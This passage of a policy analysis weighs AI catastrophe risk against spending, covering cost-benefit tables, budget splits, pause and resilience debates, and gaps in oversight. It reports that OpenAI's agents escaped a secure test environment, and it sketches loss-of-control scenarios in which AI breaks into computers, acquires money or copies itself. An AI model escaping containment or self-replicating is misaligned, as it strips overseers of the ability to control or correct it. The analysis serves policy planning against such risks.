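Cost: 15.8% × 10 years × $85,000 ≈ $134,000

Benefit: 0.33% × $10 million ≈ $33,000

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units. It values a life at 180 years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, so it counts ten years of payments as if they were one. Correcting this makes the risk needed to justify any given level of spending about ten times higher. The figures in the table's middle column for risks up to 2% come from Jones, and the other figures follow from the same equation.

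| Chance of extinction over ten years | Best share of GDP in Jones's model | Best share if all ten years of payments count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | About 33% | About 8% |
| 10% | About 40% | About 16% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. When the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing. When the risk ranged up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These figures come from the same formula, so they are probably too high as well.

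The zeros in the last column follow from the assumption that even the first dollars spent on AI safety achieve very little, so they don't show that all such spending is wasteful. On Jones's main assumptions, $10 billion would cut the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 800,000, whereas Shulman and Thornley's AI programme would need a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to be worth that sum. Early measures may well be much more effective than Jones assumes, since governments have hardly begun. But nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety spending removes, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends on that at least as much as on the size of the risk.

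### From a 0.1% chance to a 10% chance

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years span at least 0.1% to 10%. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.05% a decade, and Ord's figure for existential catastrophe to about 1%. Ahmed reported that in September 2026 the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10%. Hubinger was agreeing with a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

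To see how this affects a budget, suppose that a ministry has 10 units of money for three equally severe catastrophes. The chance is 1% for pandemics and 0.5% for nuclear war, and all three risks are equally expensive to reduce (c = 5 in the formula from the three-risk example). The best division is:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
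| 1% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 7.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate could easily change from 1% to 3% within a three-year budget, and that would move almost a third of the money to AI. Yet a ministry shouldn't follow the bottom row literally. Trained staff and good projects are scarce, so AI programmes might not be able to use all the money well, and the ministry would have to dismantle programmes against pandemics, which AI might make more likely.

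Individual measures are easier to judge. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, an American programme is worth its cost if it removes at least this share of the AI risk over ten years:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Programme costing $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15% | Never worth its cost |
| 1% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

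Low-cost measures are worth their cost across the whole range of estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe if they achieve even a little. Good candidates are incident reports, protection against the theft of models, early warning of dangerous abilities, and government staff who can test AI models. FAS found that people who consider AI overrated and people who fear superintelligence could both support better testing, more openness from developers and more expertise in government, though for different reasons. Cyber defences and pandemic monitoring are safer choices still, since they would be useful even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were zero.

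A slowdown that cost 1% of American GDP for three years would total almost $900 billion, so it belongs near the last column. On these assumptions, it could not be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%. To be worth its cost, it would have to remove about a seventh of the risk if the chance were 1%, and less than a seventieth if the chance were 10%. Much of the dispute about pausing therefore comes from different estimates of the risk, although people also disagree about whether a pause would work.

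### Pausing, resilience and restraint

Willis and colleagues list a pause until safety protocols are ready as one way to make an AI catastrophe less likely. By September 2026, people in the industry were asking for something similar. Besides Coxon's warning, European technology leaders joined calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

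Supporters of slowing AI development argue that a mistake with a very capable system might be impossible to correct, while a delayed benefit usually still arrives. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so a lasting slowdown would need a way to verify that rivals are slowing down too. A pause also improves safety only if researchers use the time well. Otherwise, developers might build up computing power and ideas during the pause and then advance faster when it ends.

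The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prioritise resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and institutions had to adapt. They therefore expect people and organisations to have time to keep control. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few organisations, because such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the companies that remain. Widespread reliance on a few models would also expose many users to the same weaknesses.

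They think defences are better placed where the harm happens. A model may receive the same request for a polite email to a company's staff whether the user is a manager or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address and the links. This argument is convincing for fraud and many cyber attacks. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where a single failure could kill millions before anyone adapts, and weakest for an AI system that works to defeat the defences.

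In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in professions with strict safety rules, and that AI could speed up its own development. Later that year, members of both camps published a list of points they agreed on, including that today's AI is a normal technology but that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be. They also agreed that governments should be able to track what developers are doing, and that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems. They still disagree, mainly about how soon AI could become that capable, and evidence can help to settle this. FAS takes a middle position and supports both resilience and controls on the models themselves, since no layer of defence is complete.

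The Trump administration refuses to restrain AI development. According to Ahmed, Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling the pace of American laboratories would give China a significant advantage. The White House reportedly told other members of the G20 group of large economies to stay away from new global rules. Supporters of this position have a serious point, because if the United States slowed down alone, the most capable AI might come from a country with weaker safeguards and different aims.

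But the argument applies only to slowing down unilaterally. It gives no reason to refuse a verified limit that also binds China, or to forgo testing or cyber defence, which need not slow anyone down. Even the America First Policy Institute, which wants the government to reject "safetyism", thinks recent AI capabilities require a new national security strategy.

British ministers stand between these positions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations in September that the leading AI laboratories were a "multiplier of risk". His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he worried most about cyber attacks, but also about biological and chemical dangers and models that exceed their instructions. He thought several unlikely steps would have to follow before any of these became an existential threat. In a written answer in March, however, he had said the government was preparing for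 the possibility of very rapid AI progress that could transform society and national security. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on common principles.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

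The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that public concern about one danger must reduce concern about another.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. Reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and the experiments measured opinions, not budgets or laws. A parliament has limited debating time and a ministry has a limited number of AI specialists, so the two kinds of harm could still compete for these resources. Measures such as incident reporting and independent testing reduce that competition because they help with both kinds of harm.

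### The gaps in AI policy

Governments can prepare for response and recovery in an AI catastrophe, although Willis and colleagues mark both as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. FAS distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which AI speeds up its own development, from the gradual handover of decisions. In the sudden case, a dangerous system might break into computers, acquire money or copy itself, and officials can prepare for each of these without knowing which system will do it. NotPetya, malicious software with no intelligence of its own, spread by itself in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion of damage. The gradual case needs a different kind of resilience, such as keeping enough trained people to take a service back from its AI system.

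The table covers mainly the United States, Britain and the European Union. It includes voluntary arrangements, which a company can leave.

| Stage | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention: safer models | European duties to test models and reduce systemic risks; published safety frameworks in California; government testing in Britain; voluntary early access in the United States | Approval before release; an accepted way to show that a model is safe; a federal American law |
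| Prevention: fewer dangerous races | American export controls on chips; talks between the United States and China | Verified limits on training; a working system for inspecting chips |
| Prevention: paying for the risk | Ordinary liability law; small amounts of private insurance | Compulsory catastrophe insurance; a fee based on the risk of a training run |
| Response: noticing a problem | Incident reports in California and the European Union, with New York and Illinois to follow in January 2027 | Reports of serious losses of control that do no harm; a duty to warn the owners of affected systems abroad |
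| Response: stopping it | Broad British emergency powers; work by two British security agencies on incidents involving AI agents; an agreed American and Chinese incident channel | A tested way to shut down one system safely; a clear legal power to order it; public rules on what triggers an international alert |
| Resilience: limiting the damage | General cyber defences, pandemic plans and emergency services; a British home defence exercise planned for 2027 | A loss-of-control scenario in the public British risk register; tested plans to run hospitals, banks and power grids without AI |
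| Resilience: recovering control | Official British analysis of AI as a chronic risk | Agreed signs that people are losing control gradually; requirements to keep staff who can take decisions back |
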